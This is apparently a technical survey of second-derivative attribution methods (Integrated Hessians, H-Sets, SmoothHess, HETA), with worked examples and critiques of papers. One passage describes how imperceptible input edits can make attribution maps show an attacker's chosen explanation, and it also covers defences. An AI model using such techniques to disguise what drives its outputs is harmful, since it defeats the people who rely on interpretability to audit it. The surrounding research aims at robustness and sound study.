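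Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that computes XOR, so its output is high when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, the output returns to its baseline and Integrated Gradients gives both features 0, as it does when both are off. Integrated Hessians gives each feature a main effect of 5.48 and each of the two off-diagonal entries −5.48. The Hessian at the input would not show this interaction, because the network is saturated there.

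### Harsanyi dividends

Integrated Hessians credits half of the output of x₁x₂ to the two features separately, even though the function is zero unless both features are nonzero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, consider this a flaw. They define a pure interaction as a function that depends on every feature in a group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. They think all of the credit for such a function should go to the group.

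The Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from cooperative game theory, does this. Let v(S) be the output when the features in group S have their input values and all others have their baseline values. The dividend of a group T is

d(T) = sum over all subsets S of T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S)

where |T| and |S| are the numbers of features. For a pair, this is v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither). *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) describes the dividend as the extra benefit of a group over its members working alone or in smaller groups. The dividends of all the groups add up to the change in output.

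The table compares the two methods at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The pair's score under Integrated Hessians is Γ₁₂ + Γ₂₁.

| Function | Integrated Hessians, each feature | Integrated Hessians, pair | Dividend, each feature | Dividend, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | ¼ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | ½ | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The last function takes the same values as XOR when each feature is 0 or 1. Switching on either feature alone raises the output by 1, which matches the dividend of 1 but not the main effect of ½.

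Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a correction that gives single features and pairs their dividends directly and uses Integrated Hessians only to divide effects that involve three or more features. For x₁x₂, the pair then gets the full score of 1.

Dividends are also linked to the Hessian. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* proves that a group's dividend is the sum of all the Taylor terms that involve exactly the features in that group. For a pair, the Hessian's off-diagonal entry gives only the lowest-order term. For example, the function x₁²x₂ has a cross derivative of zero at the baseline (0, 0), but the pair's dividend at (1, 1) is 1.

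### Replacing ReLU after training

A ReLU network needs smoothing first, because its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), but stays at 0 if only one feature changes from 0 to 1, so the pair's dividend is 1. Software that samples second derivatives would compute an interaction of zero, and the remaining first-order terms would add up to only 0.31 instead of 1.

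Janizek and colleagues therefore replace every ReLU in the trained network with the softplus function log(1 + e^(βz))/β, without retraining. This function approaches ReLU as β increases. They cite an earlier proof that the replacement barely changes the outputs or the first-order scores.

That isn't enough to guarantee the same interactions. In the example above, the output rises by 1 and each feature has an Integrated Gradients score of ½, whatever the value of β. But the interaction score Γ₁₂ depends on β. With β = 10, it is 0.169, close to its limit of 0.173 as the corner gets sharper. With β = 1, it is 0.059, about two thirds lower.

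If β is very large, the second derivative becomes a tall, narrow spike, which a coarse sum over the path can miss. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues derive a limit on the number of path points needed, and this limit grows with the square of β. In untrained networks with five and ten layers, they also found that a smaller β made the scores add up correctly with fewer points. They needed fewer than 300 points in general and often only about 50. A smaller β therefore reduces computation but makes the scores describe the original network less accurately. Repeating the calculation with a larger β would show whether the interactions depend on it.

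Averaging the network over Gaussian noise is another way to obtain a Hessian. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, avoid derivatives by running the original network with each of two features on or off and combining the four outputs as in the pair's dividend. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), this gives the full interaction of 1.

### Tests on simulated data, sentences and drugs

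To test Integrated Hessians against known interactions, Janizek and colleagues generated data with ten random features. The label was a weighted sum of the joint effects of 20 of the 45 possible pairs. They trained a network on this data and ranked the pairs with each method. They then multiplied the top-ranked pairs' terms in the label by random noise, retrained the network and recorded its error, which rises faster when the ranking is better.

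They repeated the test with five kinds of joint effect, including products and maximums. On all five, Integrated Hessians beat every heuristic method, including the plain Hessian at the input, and did about as well as two much slower methods based on Shapley values. The setting was favourable because the data had few features and no joint effects among three or more features. The result is still direct evidence that second derivatives along a path identify interactions better than second derivatives at one point.

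"Explaining Explanations" compares two models trained to judge film reviews on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and both "not" and "bad". DistilBERT uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so its interaction scores describe the original model rather than a smoothed version.

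Saturation also shows up as an interaction. DistilBERT classified "a bad movie" as negative with 99.81% confidence, and "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" with 99.84%. The output can barely fall further, so each extra adjective reduces what the others contribute, and pairs of negative adjectives get positive interactions.

Tsang and colleagues object that people can easily misread such a score. "Bad" and "awful" are both negative, so a positive score for the pair looks like a mistake. Their method, Archipelago, scores a group as the model's output with only that group present minus its output at the baseline. This gives the two words a negative score. Janizek and colleagues reply that this is the group's total contribution rather than its interaction. Both numbers are useful, because the pair makes the review more negative, but by less than the sum of the two words' separate effects.

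Some other interactions in DistilBERT made less sense. In one review, "a" and "good" interacted negatively, and Janizek and colleagues could only suggest possible causes, including saturation and an odd pattern in the model.

Outside evidence supported one result, a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin in a network trained on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The real interaction could be calculated from measurements of each drug alone, which the network had never seen. Integrated Hessians gave higher scores to samples where the drugs truly reinforced each other than to samples where they didn't (p = 0.0002).

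### The cost of scoring every pair

With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is 45 pairs for ten features, 124,750 for 500, and about 11.3 billion for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. One Hessian–vector product gives one row of the Hessian, so Integrated Hessians needs one product for every feature at every point on the path. With 256 points, the image would take about 38.5 million products. A sentence of 20 tokens would take only about 5,000, because a single product can cover a token's whole embedding.

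Exact Shapley-based scores take far more computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. In a timing test on 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a sampled version would take 1,000 hours, while Integrated Hessians finished. But *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) calls Integrated Hessians "prohibitively slow" even for pairs, and nearly impossible to run for larger groups with current software.

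### H-Sets

Mehrotra and colleagues designed H-Sets for images. It computes only a few rows of the Hessian and merges the interacting pixels into groups:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a separate network that outlines regions in pictures, divides the image. The pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score inside a region becomes the seed.
2. H-Sets computes the seed's row of the Hessian of the class logit and adds the pixels whose entries exceed 0.5.
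3. If the group is still too small, the search continues from the pixels just added, up to 2,000 features for ImageNet pictures or 3,000 for bird pictures.
4. The process repeats with seeds from other regions until there are five groups.

This network also needs smoothing. Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus gave noisy interactions, so they instead replaced ReLU's slope with a function that changes mainly near the corner.

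The merging step relies on the fact that if a large group interacts, all its subsets do too, but the reverse isn't true. For example, in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, merging the two pairs gives a group of three, although the dividend of all three together is zero. The search also keeps only positive entries, so it would skip a pair like the one in XOR, where the cross derivative is negative.

Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian can underestimate interactions where the model is saturated, so they use it only to find the groups and score them with first derivatives along a path. This only partly solves the problem, because a pixel that the Hessian misses may never enter a group.

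To score a group, H-Sets draws 50 to 100 random subsets of the group's pixels. For each subset, it takes the difference between the input and a black image, sets it to zero outside the subset, and scales it to length 1 to get a direction. It then averages the absolute slope of the output in that direction along the straight path from the black image to the input. The group's score is the sum of these averages over all the subsets.

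Mehrotra and colleagues describe this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but it lacks the minus signs that remove the effects of smaller groups. For example, x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, so the pair's dividend at (1, 1) is 0. The H-Sets sum over all subsets is 1 + 1 + √2, or about 3.4. This also exceeds the total change in output, which is 2, although Mehrotra and colleagues state that the scores can't exceed that change. The score is better understood as a measure of how strongly the output responds to the group as a whole.

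### How much the segmentation contributes

H-Sets had the highest faithfulness score in all eight combinations of network and dataset in the main comparison, which included Integrated Gradients, Archipelago, CAFO and CASO. Higher scores are better. The table adds results for DeepLIFT, which uses no second derivatives and compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input. It also includes results for versions of H-Sets from which Mehrotra and colleagues removed parts.

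| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | H-Sets | H-Sets without SAM | H-Sets with random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
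| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Removing SAM lowered the score by a small amount, 0.03 on average, but H-Sets then beat Integrated Gradients in only four of the eight combinations. Keeping SAM but choosing the seeds at random lowered the score by 0.09 on average. Much of H-Sets' performance therefore comes from Integrated Gradients, which picks the seeds.

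The Hessian's contribution is harder to judge because Mehrotra and colleagues didn't test a version that grows the groups without it. Changing the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 had little effect on the faithfulness score. They interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the exact choice of interacting pixels matters little. DeepLIFT, which uses no second derivatives, beat H-Sets on two of the ImageNet networks. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet picture, while Integrated Gradients took at most 0.25 seconds.

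The maps are highly concentrated, which Mehrotra and colleagues count as an advantage. The concentration results largely from the design, since five groups of 2,000 features cover at most about 7% of a 224 by 224 colour image.

A segmentation model trained to outline objects could also make an explanation look sensible when the classifier isn't. Mehrotra and colleagues tested this on DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a planted patch that is correlated with the correct answer. A classifier trained on these images can learn to use the patch instead of the digit, and H-Sets highlighted the patch. They argue that SAM only helps to group the pixels, while the gradients and scores come from the classifier. In their pseudocode, SAM does even less than they describe, because its regions determine only where the seeds lie and don't stop a group from spreading into another region.

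This is encouraging, but the evidence is a single figure without measurements. The patch is also a compact shape that SAM can probably outline by itself. A faint texture spread over the whole picture would be a harder test, because no region would correspond to it.

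## Smoothing ReLU networks to steady gradients and to obtain second derivatives

On a plateau, the gradient is too small to show a feature's influence. Where a function bends sharply, the gradient may be large, but it changes so fast that a tiny edit to the input can produce a different explanation of the same prediction.

### Choosing the explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new explanation. In one example, they took a photograph of a dog and the attribution map of a photograph of a cat. They then used gradient descent to find an edit to the dog picture that minimised

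(distance between the edited picture's map and the cat's map)² + γ · (change in the network's output)²

where γ sets how strongly the search avoids changing the output.

To adjust a gradient map, the search needs the Hessian, the derivative of the gradient, which is zero in a ReLU network. The search therefore used softplus in place of ReLU, and for most methods softplus's sharpness β was raised from 10 to 100 to bring it closer to ReLU. The edited pictures were then tested on the original network.

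They attacked six attribution methods on the image classifier VGG-16, using 100 pictures for each. The methods included the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The edits to the pictures were hardly visible, and the new attribution maps closely matched the target maps. For one picture, the new map read "this explanation was manipulated". No picture changed class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave similar results.

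Completeness does not protect against this attack. The edit leaves the baseline unchanged and barely changes the output, so the Integrated Gradients scores for the original and edited pictures have almost the same total, no matter how differently they are distributed across the pixels.

### The curvature bound and softplus

Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to curvature. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface is nearly flat, the gradient keeps almost the same direction as the input moves along it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient can turn a long way over a short distance. For a softplus network, they proved that

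change in the gradient's direction ≤ K · D ≤ β · C · D

Here K is the largest curvature of the surface near the picture, D is the distance travelled along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The surface's curvature equals the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient, so a short gradient changes direction more easily than a long one. A nearly saturated network, whose gradient is short, can therefore also have an unstable map. The theorem excludes the worst cases by assuming that the gradient has some minimum length.

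Lowering β guarantees a steadier gradient, but because the bound is only an upper limit, an attack may still fail when β is high. C combines the weights of every layer, so in a deep network the bound may be too high to rule out much.

In the earlier example x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) changes the first feature's slope from 1 to 0. With softplus, the slope changes from 0.73 to 0.27 when β = 100, and only from 0.5025 to 0.4975 when β = 1. But smoothing also changes the slopes at inputs that aren't close to the corner. At (1.5, 1), the slope for x₂ is 0 in the original function and 0.38 in the softplus version with β = 1.

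As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues proposed computing the explanation from a softplus copy of the network, with β around 1, and using the original network for predictions. Lowering β brought the manipulated maps back towards the original ones. An attacker who knows about the defence can target the softplus copy directly, but these attacks matched their targets less well. The experiments measured stability rather than faithfulness. At small β, the gradient maps also became more similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation, so smoothing changed the content of the explanation as well as its stability.

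### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had already proposed a different kind of smoothing. Their method adds random noise to a picture many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + δ)

∇f is the gradient, and δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the width of the noise, drawn separately for each feature.

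"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" examines why gradient maps look noisy. One test tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while the whole image changed too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient. The paper concludes that a local average of the gradient would be more meaningful than its value at any one point.

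"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that on the Inception v3 network, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and averaging gradients over more than about 50 noisy copies of a picture made little visible difference. In a sample of 200 pictures, the paper found these maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. This comparison was made by eye, and the paper acknowledges that scattered bright pixels might accurately show how the network decides, in which case averaging would remove real information.

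Softplus and SmoothGrad are closely related. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a single ReLU unit, switching to softplus gives exactly the gradient averaged over noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution, whose width is inversely proportional to β. The equivalence is not exact in deeper networks, but the two methods produced similar-looking maps and similar protection against attacks. Softplus needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

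Adding noise also creates inputs that can't exist. For a black pixel, half of the noisy values are darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add noise to the finished map, and estimates their share at up to 12.6%.

### Lower curvature through the learning rate

The curvature of the network itself depends on how it was trained. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, reduced this curvature by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

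A simple case shows why this could work. If the training error is ½aw² for a single weight w, its curvature is a, and a training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. The weight settles at the minimum only if a is below 2/η. Above that, each step overshoots by more than the last. A high learning rate therefore prevents training from settling in sharply curved minima.

This limits curvature with respect to the weights, while attribution depends on curvature with respect to the input. These are related because the first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so changing an input has much the same effect as changing some weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that a higher learning rate lowers the limit on input curvature on average, under several assumptions about the end of training. They checked one assumption, about how signals in the layers grow relative to their sensitivity,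 only on a three-layer network for handwritten digits.

They then trained networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and searched for small image edits that changed the direction of the gradient map as much as possible without changing the prediction. Sensitivity is the distance between the maps before and after the edit, with both scaled to length 1. It is 0 for identical maps and 2 for opposite ones.

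| Method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the size of the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Softplus from the start of training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

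The high learning rate worked about as well as the explicit penalty, and the penalty made training about four times slower. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, needed a learning rate ten times lower in its final layer to keep training stable.

In the last row, swapping softplus into the trained ResNet50 made its maps almost perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance. A softplus copy this inaccurate can't explain the original network's predictions, however stable its maps are.

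But the search for harmful edits may have been too weak. Mehrpanah and colleagues explained the log-probability. In a ReLU network, its Hessian comes entirely from softmax, so the Hessian can't guide the search towards the kinks inside the network. Their test with random edits doesn't have this problem, and it showed a smaller improvement for ResNet50, with sensitivity falling from 0.23 to 0.15. For ViT-B/16, sensitivity fell from 0.05 to 0.01.

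Results on smaller datasets were less consistent. With ResNet18 on the CIFAR10 photographs, the high learning rate reduced the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised that of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14. It also did not steady explanations based on a transformer's attention weights. On Imagenette, it raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines these weights across layers, from 0.12 to 0.35.

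### From averaged gradients to a Hessian

Smoothing can also supply the second derivatives that a ReLU network lacks. Softplus does this by changing every unit, as in Integrated Hessians. Torop and colleagues instead smooth the output of the whole network, using the same noise as SmoothGrad. Their method, SmoothHess, computes the Hessian of

h(x) = average of f(x + δ) = ∫ f(z) · q(z − x) dz

where q is the bell-shaped density of the noise. The integral is a weighted average of the network's outputs at all points z, with the largest weights near x. When x moves, the outputs f(z) stay the same and only the weights change. The weights change smoothly, so h has derivatives of every order even though f has corners.

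The gradient of h is the average gradient of f, which is SmoothGrad. The obvious next step would be to average the Hessian of f, but that gives zero, because a random point almost never falls exactly on a kink. The way round this is to differentiate the weights instead. Let gᵢ be the network's slope along feature i. Then

∂h/∂xᵢ = ∫ gᵢ(z) · q(z − x) dz

For Gaussian noise of width σ, the derivative of q(z − x) with respect to xⱼ is q(z − x) · (zⱼ − xⱼ)/σ². Since zⱼ − xⱼ is the noise δⱼ, this gives

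∂²h/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = average of gᵢ(x + δ) · δⱼ/σ²

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives and the noise. It is positive if feature i's slope tends to be higher when the noise raises feature j.

This is a form of Stein's lemma from statistics, which equates a function's average slope under Gaussian noise with the average of the function times δ/σ². The lemma doesn't apply directly to the gradient of a ReLU network, which jumps at the kinks and has a slope of zero everywhere else. Torop and colleagues proved that the average of the gradient times δ/σ² still equals the Hessian of the smoothed network.

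At the origin, every derivative of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) is zero, but smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 gives nonzero first and second derivatives. The unit switches on when the noise δ₁ + δ₂ exceeds 2, which happens in 7.9% of samples. Both slopes are 1 in those samples and 0 in the rest, so the smoothed gradient is 0.079 for each feature. With this noise, the second derivative is the average of the slope times δ₁. Since δ₁ averages 1.32 when the unit is on, that average is 0.079 · 1.32, or 0.104. All four entries of the Hessian have this value because the function depends only on the sum of the two features.

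### The number of samples

In practice, SmoothHess draws n noise vectors, multiplies each gradient by its noise vector and averages the products. It then averages the resulting matrix with its transpose, because a finite sample may not give a symmetric matrix. The same gradients also provide SmoothGrad with almost no extra computation.

Torop and colleagues proved that the estimate is within an error ε of the true matrix, in every direction, with probability at least 1 − γ if

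n ≥ (4/ε²) · (C√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²

Here d is the number of features, and C and c are constants that depend on the network and the noise. The full theorem takes the larger of two expressions of this form. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Going from a handwritten digit with 784 pixels to a colour image with 150,528 features would multiply the main term by 192 if the constants stayed the same. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants, so a user can't calculate from it how many samples a particular network needs.

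Storing the Hessian is a more immediate problem for large images. Torop and colleagues suggest estimating only its leading eigenvectors. This is feasible because the Hessian's product with a vector v is the average of ∇f(x + δ) · (δ·v)/σ², which can be computed without forming the matrix.

### Tests of SmoothHess

Torop and colleagues first tested whether SmoothHess weights all directions around the input equally. They trained a network with two input features to compute kx₁x₂, where k was 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant, so the average interaction around the origin is 2.5. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 at every smoothing width except the smallest. The Hessian of the softplus version gave that value only within a narrow range of β, because softplus smooths each unit separately and can favour some directions over others.

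They then used the Taylor expansion to predict the network's output at random points within a given distance of a picture. The table shows the mean squared error for the predicted class's logit on 100 CIFAR10 pictures.

| Derivatives used | Distance 0.25 | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.30 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.0021 | 0.033 | 0.25 |
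| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.00098 | 0.022 | 0.12 |

Smoothing the gradient reduced the error by a factor of 10 to 23, and adding SmoothHess reduced it by a further factor of 4 to 13. Across three datasets, two kinds of output and three distances, the combination had the lowest error in all 18 comparisons. Only three noise widths were tried for it, compared with more than 100 values of β for softplus.

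The advantage over softplus is close to what one would expect mathematically, because under Gaussian noise the average gradient and Hessian give the coefficients of the quadratic that best fits the network over the noisy points. With thousands of features, noise of standard deviation σ moves a picture by a distance of about σ√d, where d is the number of features, and Torop and colleagues matched this distance to the one used in the test. The drop in error from adding the Hessian is more informative, because it shows that a quadratic model describes the network near a picture much better than a linear one does.

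That advantage was smaller when they used the derivatives to choose an edit that would change the prediction, and most of the benefit came from smoothing the gradient. For edits of length 0.3 on CIFAR10, SmoothGrad cut the share of predictions that stayed the same from 41.0% to 27.5%. Adding SmoothHess lowered it only to 26.5%, a difference of two pictures in 200. SmoothHess gave the best or equal best result in 14 of 15 comparisons, but for the longest edits on CIFAR10 it raised the share of unchanged predictions from 0% to 4.5%.

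Another way to get a Hessian is to train a second network to predict the gradient of the first, and then differentiate the second network. Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan tried this in *Second Glance* on two tables of customer and income data. They compared the signs of the resulting interactions with the signs of those SHAP found in a separate model trained on the same data. The signs agreed 45.4% of the time on one dataset and 50.4% on the other. Random signs would also agree about half the time, though the paper presents these results as validation. The method also has a hidden smoothing width, because the second network must turn jumps in the gradient into slopes, whose steepness depends on the network's design and training.

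### The width of the noise

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the origin, the result depends on whether the noise reaches the point where the unit switches on:

| Width of the noise | Smoothed gradient, each feature | Smoothed second derivative, each entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000000000008 | 0.00000000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| 2 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 4 | 0.362 | 0.066 |

Both derivatives are negligible without smoothing or with a smoothing width of 0.2, but clearly nonzero with a width of 1. Wide enough smoothing therefore restores the signal in the first derivative as well as the second, so a user who only wants to know whether the features can matter could use SmoothGrad without computing second derivatives.

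The derivatives restored by smoothing describe the smoothed function, which can differ a lot from the original. Raising x₁ from 0 to 2.1 increases the original output by 0.1. With a smoothing width of 1, the smoothed gradient gives an estimate of 0.17, and adding the second derivative worsens it to 0.39. Raising x₁ from 0 to 3 increases the original output by 1. The gradient estimate is then 0.24, and adding the second derivative improves it to 0.70.

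No smoothing width is correct for every purpose, so the user has to choose one, just as the user of a path method has to choose a baseline. A narrow width describes the network's response to small changes, while a wide one includes effects that appear only after large changes.

The width of the smoothing noise can reverse the sign of an interaction. Torop and colleagues trained a network on data in which two features had an interaction of 1 within 1.2 of the origin and −5 farther out. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 1 when the noise was narrow, and the value fell towards −5 as the width approached 1. Because the score for the same network and input can vary this much, it means little unless the width is reported with it.

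## HETA: second derivatives in token attribution for language models

Integrated Hessians and SmoothHess smooth ReLU networks before using second derivatives. Most current language models don't need this step because their activation functions are already smooth. At ICLR 2026, Pramanik and colleagues presented Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA), which uses the Hessian to score the tokens of a prompt. Their main example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), doesn't support using second derivatives, because the Hessian is also zero on the plateau where the gradient is zero. But HETA has two other components, and its reported scores are far above those of earlier methods.

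### The case for three signals

Pramanik and colleagues argue that existing methods each miss part of a token's influence. Attention weights show which tokens a model draws on, but changing the weights often leaves the prediction the same. Gradients describe only small changes to the input, and Integrated Gradients depends on a baseline. Many methods were also designed for models that read a whole text and make one prediction, while a generative language model makes a new prediction for every token it generates.

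HETA combines three quantities to score token i's influence on the next token:

scoreᵢ = Mᵢ · (β·Sᵢ + γ·Iᵢ)

Mᵢ is a gate based on attention, Sᵢ measures curvature, and Iᵢ measures how much the prediction changes when token i is masked. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5.

The gate starts from attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers to estimate how much of each token reaches the position where the model makes its prediction. HETA multiplies this estimate by the size of what each attention head passes on, then scales the results so that all tokens' gates add up to 1. A token with no path to the prediction gets a gate of zero, but ordinary softmax attention gives every earlier token some weight, so the gate lowers scores without removing any token entirely.

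Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking token i, for example by setting its embedding to zero. Masking is a large change, so it can reveal influence beyond a plateau. In the earlier softmax example, where p = 0.999 and the margin falls by 10, the KL divergence is 3.13, so the masking term captures influence that the Hessian term almost entirely misses.

The formula doesn't include the gradient, so a purely linear effect on the log-probability can change the score only through the masking term. All three quantities are also non-negative, so a token that makes the prediction less likely gets a positive score, just like one that makes it more likely.

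Because the gate multiplies the other terms, low attention can cancel strong evidence from masking. Without the Hessian term, a token with a KL divergence of 3.13 and a gate of 0.01 scores 0.016, while a token with a divergence of 0.1 and a gate of 0.5 scores 0.025. Yet Pramanik and colleagues warn that attention alone isn't a faithful attribution signal.

The sum of S and I also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a model stored every embedding at twice its size and halved it before use, its predictions and the effect of setting an embedding to zero would stay the same, but the Hessian would be a quarter as large. A curvature weight of 0.5 therefore gives curvature a different influence on the sum in each model.

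### How HETA estimates curvature

The Hessian here contains the second derivatives of the next token's log-probability with respect to every number in every embedding. GPT-J uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 512 tokens would need a matrix with about 4.4 trillion entries. HETA instead estimates each token's curvature from Hessian–vector products:

1. Draw a random +1 or −1 for each number in token i's embedding, and use 0 for every other token.
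2. Multiply the Hessian by this vector.
3. Keep only the part of the result that belongs to token i, and add up the absolute values.
4. Repeat with new random signs and average the totals.

This procedure uses only the block of the Hessian in which both derivatives are taken with respect to token i. The appendix instead defines Sᵢ as the sum of absolute values across token i's entire rows, including the entries shared with other tokens. Those entries contain the interactions between tokens, which Pramanik and colleagues give as one of the main reasons for using the Hessian.

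The difference between the appendix's definition and the main text's estimator matters when a prompt contains the same evidence twice. Suppose two tokens each have an embedding of one number, and the log-probability is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ plus a constant. At (1, 1), the gradient is zero, and masking either token alone doesn't change the log-probability because the other still provides the evidence. The cross derivative is −1, so the appendix's definition gives each token a curvature of 1. The main text's estimator gives both tokens 0, so HETA's complete score is also 0. In this example, the estimator discards information that the Hessian provides but masking and the gradient do not.

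The random signs cause a smaller discrepancy within a token's own block, where positive and negative terms can cancel. For a two-number embedding whose block contains four ones, the absolute values add up to 4, but the estimator gives 2 on average. Pramanik and colleagues also allow a substitute based on the Fisher information, which doesn't use the network's second derivatives.

More seriously, HETA's theoretical guarantee can't hold as stated. A theorem in the appendix gives an upper bound on HETA's error when its scores are used to reconstruct the effect of masking. The bound is the error of a gradient-only estimate, which shrinks with the square of the change to the embeddings, minus a curvature term that shrinks only in proportion to the change. For a small enough change, the bound is negative, but the error is an absolute value and can't be negative.

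The appendix also weakens the argument that second derivatives help in flat regions. It says a gradient-only estimate may have little error in flat directions, "precisely when curvature-aware terms like HETA's Hessian component are least needed". This is true if the function stays flat all the way to the masked input. Otherwise, the Hessian at the original input also misses the change, as in the softplus example.

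### Runtime and memory

By default, Pramanik and colleagues reduce computation by approximating the Hessian with a rank-64 matrix and splitting long inputs into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. For Llama-3.1-70B, they also compute curvature only in the last six layers. The table gives their figures for 1,000 inputs of 1,024 tokens, or 500 inputs of 2,048 tokens for Llama.

| Model | Full version, time | Full version, memory | Low-rank with windows, time | Low-rank with windows, memory |
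|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 455 s | 53.2 GB | 245 s | 31.7 GB |
| Phi-3 14B | 520 s | 47.0 GB | 275 s | 30.2 GB |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 310 s | 24.0 GB | 180 s | 16.1 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,180 s | 74.5 GB | 620 s | 49.7 GB |

The HETA paper estimates that the full version takes about 1.4 times as long as methods based on gradients or masking. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a gradient for the whole prompt takes one backward pass, while HETA needs a separate masked prediction and at least one Hessian–vector product for every token.

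The reported times also look too short. GPT-J needs about 12 billion arithmetic operations per token, so even at the peak speed of the A100 graphics card used in the tests, the masked predictions alone would take nearly three hours for 1,000 inputs of 512 tokens. Reusing the unchanged text before each masked token would roughly halve that. The reported time for the whole method is under eight minutes, and it is the same for 512 tokens as for 1,024. This may be because the real texts were much shorter than stated, since the three benchmarks' prompts average only 35 to 50 tokens.

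Another drawback of windows is that the pseudocode scales the gates to add up to 1 within each window, so a window of irrelevant text gets as much total weight as the window with the evidence.

It is unclear how Pramanik and colleagues fitted Llama-3.1-70B on the single 80 GB card they used for everything. The model takes up about 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, and they don't mention compressing the weights. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, fitted the instruction-tuned version on one such card by storing the weights in 4 bits.

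### Soft-NC and Soft-NS

HETA's main results use two measures of faithfulness, Soft-NC (normalised soft comprehensiveness) and Soft-NS (normalised soft sufficiency). *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced them for text classifiers, and *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) adapted them to generative models.

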